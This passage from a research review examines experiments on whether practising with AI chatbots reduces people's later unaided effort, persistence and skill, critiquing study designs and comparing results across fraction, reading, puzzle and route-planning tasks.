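Liu and colleagues conclude that AI makes people less persistent, but people who copy answers also get less practice. One of the three fraction test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, exactly repeated a practice problem. People who worked alone had already tried to solve it, while many in the AI group had probably only copied the answer. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged people working alone to use pen and paper and take their time, but did not give the AI group this advice. Because of these instructions, some people who had worked alone may have started the test with a pen in hand.

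Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading results, because five questions are unlikely to change how well adults read. For this test, the researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. Judging by the percentages, the AI group skipped about 20 of its 255 test questions, while the other group skipped two or three of 249. This looks like reduced effort, though only a few people can have been responsible.

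Skipped problems also count as unsolved. In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in solving, so at most about half of the lost performance comes from people not trying. The rest comes from wrong answers.

It is also unclear how long these effects last. The test came immediately after the AI was taken away and had only three problems. Someone annoyed at losing a chatbot might skip a fraction problem but be willing to do one an hour later.

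### People who asked for answers

In the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers directly | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% |

Only the people who asked for answers did clearly worse than the people who had no AI. They also skipped 13% of the test problems, compared with 7% for the people who had no AI. All four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start.

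But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the chatbot did every problem themselves, just like people who never had one. Yet they solved 89% of the test problems (third row), 12 points more than the people without a chatbot, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. They must have already been better at fractions or more motivated, which didn't show on the easy problems. The people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less motivated, so some of their poor performance probably has nothing to do with AI.

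The same doubt applies to two other studies, because neither assigned people a way of using the AI. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), people put six objects in order using logical clues, and could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal some positions. Once the AI was gone, heavy users placed 4.15 objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for people who had started at a similar level and never asked for help. Light users did no worse than similar people who hadn't used it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved board-game puzzles with a chatbot and then without it. Those who asked it directly for solutions tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.22), and those who explained their thinking to it tended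 to do better (0.36).

An experiment that changed how people used a chatbot gives better evidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems with a chatbot and then do six alone. The chatbot offered guidance, but gave a complete answer only to people who explicitly asked for one. Some participants, chosen at random, saw feedback after each problem on how they had used the chatbot and what this meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. This suggests that asking for answers does some harm, although the interval for the improvement (an odds ratio of 0.98 to 2.33) just includes no effect. The feedback also told people to pay attention to their own understanding, which could have helped by itself.

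Maier and colleagues found no significant loss from practising with the chatbot without feedback. Participants who had it solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for those who practised alone. The researchers suggest it mattered that participants had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, which fewer than 40% of those with the plain chatbot ever did. These results may not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose second experiment found a 6-point loss. That loss falls within a rough 95% interval for Maier and colleagues' difference, calculated from the published averages, which runs from 11 points worse after AI to 5 points better.

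In the same data, people without feedback who had asked for a complete answer on one problem asked again on the next 70% of the time. People with feedback did so 56% of the time. The 70% partly reflects people who would have asked every time anyway, so it does not measure how much one request leads to another. But the lower rate with feedback suggests that some of the repetition is easy to interrupt.

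### Did help on hard problems or easy ones do the damage?

Liu and colleagues' experiments cannot show whether the difficulty of earlier tasks affects effort and persistence after the AI is taken away. In both fraction experiments, the problems got harder for everyone, from single steps such as 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. The AI was available throughout this progression, so nobody had it only for easy or only for hard problems. The reading questions came in random order and did not have easy and hard versions.

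Help with either easy or hard problems could be responsible. Someone who gets help with 5/6 − 1/3 misses practice at finding a common denominator, which two of the three test problems require. Someone who gets help with a three-step problem avoids the struggle that, according to the researchers, teaches people what they can do. Comparing people who asked for help at different points wouldn't show which is responsible, because anyone who needs help with 5/6 − 1/3 is probably weaker at maths than someone who asks only about the longest problems. An experimenter would have to give some people AI for a set number of easy problems and others AI for the same number of hard ones, then test everyone on both kinds.

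No published experiment seems to have varied the difficulty of earlier tasks and then measured effort and persistence after taking the AI away. *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning* (Abel, 2026) describes a registered trial that ends with an unaided test, but the trial studies incentives and time, not difficulty.

One large trial did vary the difficulty of practice problems, though in a different way. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues studied 770 students at ten Taipei high schools who took a five-month course in Python programming. All had the same chatbot tutor, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. Half did practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels, using the student's code and conversations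 with the tutor to estimate how much they had learned.

Students with the adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier* (Bailey, 2026) reports that these students spent more time, made more attempts and had better conversations with the tutor, and that their gain did not come from doing more problems or harder ones. The Hechinger Report adds that students who already knew some Python did just as well with problems in a fixed order.

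This suggests that how well a problem suits the student matters more than whether it is hard or easy. The explanation is less certain than the exam result, because the researchers randomized the order of problems but not the students' engagement. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed students. The exam measured what students could do alone and did not test whether they would choose to use AI next time.

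### A task can feel harder after losing an aid

Liu and colleagues suggest that losing AI could lead people back to it. After watching a chatbot solve a problem in seconds, people may expect such problems to take seconds. Solving one without AI would then feel slow and tiring, which would make it more attractive to give the next one to the chatbot. The researchers did not ask participants how hard the problems felt, so this remains a hypothesis.

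Florean and colleagues asked this question in their 2026 experiments on route planning. In one, 167 students planned the shortest route through eight places on a map, following two rules about the order of visits. Some students did six maps with visual aids, then four without. One version of the aids highlighted the places to visit, and a fuller version also showed the ordering rules as arrows and provided a box for notes. Another group did all ten maps without aids. The table gives these groups' averages for the last four maps, which they all did without aids.

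| | Perceived difficulty (1 to 7) | Time per map |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the full aids | 5.41 | 267 seconds |
| Lost the partial aids | 5.12 | 253 seconds |
| Never had aids | 4.71 | 218 seconds |

Taken together, students who had lost their aids rated the maps as significantly harder and more effortful than students who had never had aids did, and they took significantly longer. Their routes were also less efficient (18% longer than the best route, compared with 14%), but that difference could be due to chance.

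The students who never had aids had already practised on six unaided maps, which might explain the result. The published averages allow a fairer comparison, between students who were all planning without aids for the first time. Three groups, including two that got aids later, did their first six maps unaided. They rated these maps about 4.5 for difficulty and took about 216 seconds on each. Students who lost their aids rated their first unaided maps about 5.3 and took about 260 seconds on each, even though they had already done six maps with aids. The two sets of maps were different, though the researchers had chosen them to be comparable, so the test is imperfect. Still, it suggests that having had the aids made unaided planning harder, beyond the lack of practice.

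Florean and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of changing strategy. A student can see a rough route at a glance when the places are highlighted, but without highlights has to find the places, remember them and plan in stages. In their other experiment, students who lost the use of a pen took about 70 seconds longer per map, while students who gained one saved only about 30 seconds. This imbalance disappeared among students with a better memory for locations.

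All of the maps were hard, so neither experiment shows what happens when people lose an aid on easy ones. The effect would probably be smaller, since an easy route takes little planning with or without highlights.

This effect is less evident with a chatbot. Maier and colleagues asked people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how much mental effort their final test had required. People who had practised with the plain chatbot averaged 7.77 and those who had practised alone averaged 7.57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But about a third of the people with the chatbot never used it, and most never asked it for a complete answer, so they lost less help than the students with highlighted maps did.

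### Would people go back to the AI?

If unaided work feels harder after a period with AI, people should be more willing to use AI when they get it back, though the increase may be modest. In Yu and colleagues' third study, each extra point of perceived difficulty was associated with about 30% higher odds of having used AI. Students who lost their visual aids rated the maps about half a point harder than students who never had them. If the same relationship held, that half-point difference would raise the odds of using AI by about 16%, whereas working with AI on the exposure tasks roughly doubled the odds.

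This argument combines results from very different tasks and assumes that perceived difficulty causes people to use AI. The contrast with unaided work also probably explains little of the carryover that Yu and colleagues found. Their participants went straight from using the chatbot to tasks where they could use it again, so many of them never had to work without it.

Having to work alone could also make people rely on AI less afterward, if they discover that they can manage. The published results don't show whether this is more common than the opposite effect. In Florean and colleagues' pen experiment, some students lost the pen and then got it back, but the paper averages their use of it with that of students who had not yet lost it. Liu and colleagues never gave people the chatbot back. Researchers could easily add a few problems at the end, with the chatbot in the sidebar again, and see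 who opens it. Giving some people easy practice and others hard practice beforehand would test whether earlier difficulty affects that choice.

### Choosing harder work

People can also avoid effort by choosing an easier task. *Choosing Challenge*, a registered trial by Kuruvila and colleagues, studies this choice. Participants answer easy or difficult questions, with or without a chatbot, then choose between basic and harder work. The trial has no results yet.

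The trial varies the pay and whether AI is available, so it could show how much people value having AI for harder work. For example, someone might accept the harder questions for an extra $1 with AI but want an extra $3 without it (these figures are invented). Having AI for that work would then be worth $2 to them. If help on difficult questions increases reliance more than help on easy ones, this value should be higher among people who had the chatbot for difficult questions. If AI makes people less willing to struggle whether it helped with easy or difficult questions, both groups should want more extra pay for harder work without AI. The registration does not list the value of having AI as an outcome, but the researchers may be able to calculate it from the planned choices.

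Participants get the work they chose 75% of the time and the alternative otherwise, so the researchers can see how people perform on harder work they tried to avoid. Those who do well on it underestimated their ability, while those who do badly may have judged it correctly.

A random selection of participants in the trial also see a message meant to remove the stigma of using AI. If some people avoid a chatbot because it feels like cheating, the message should change their choices even though it contains no information about how well AI works. That would help separate what people think they are allowed to do from what they feel able to do alone.
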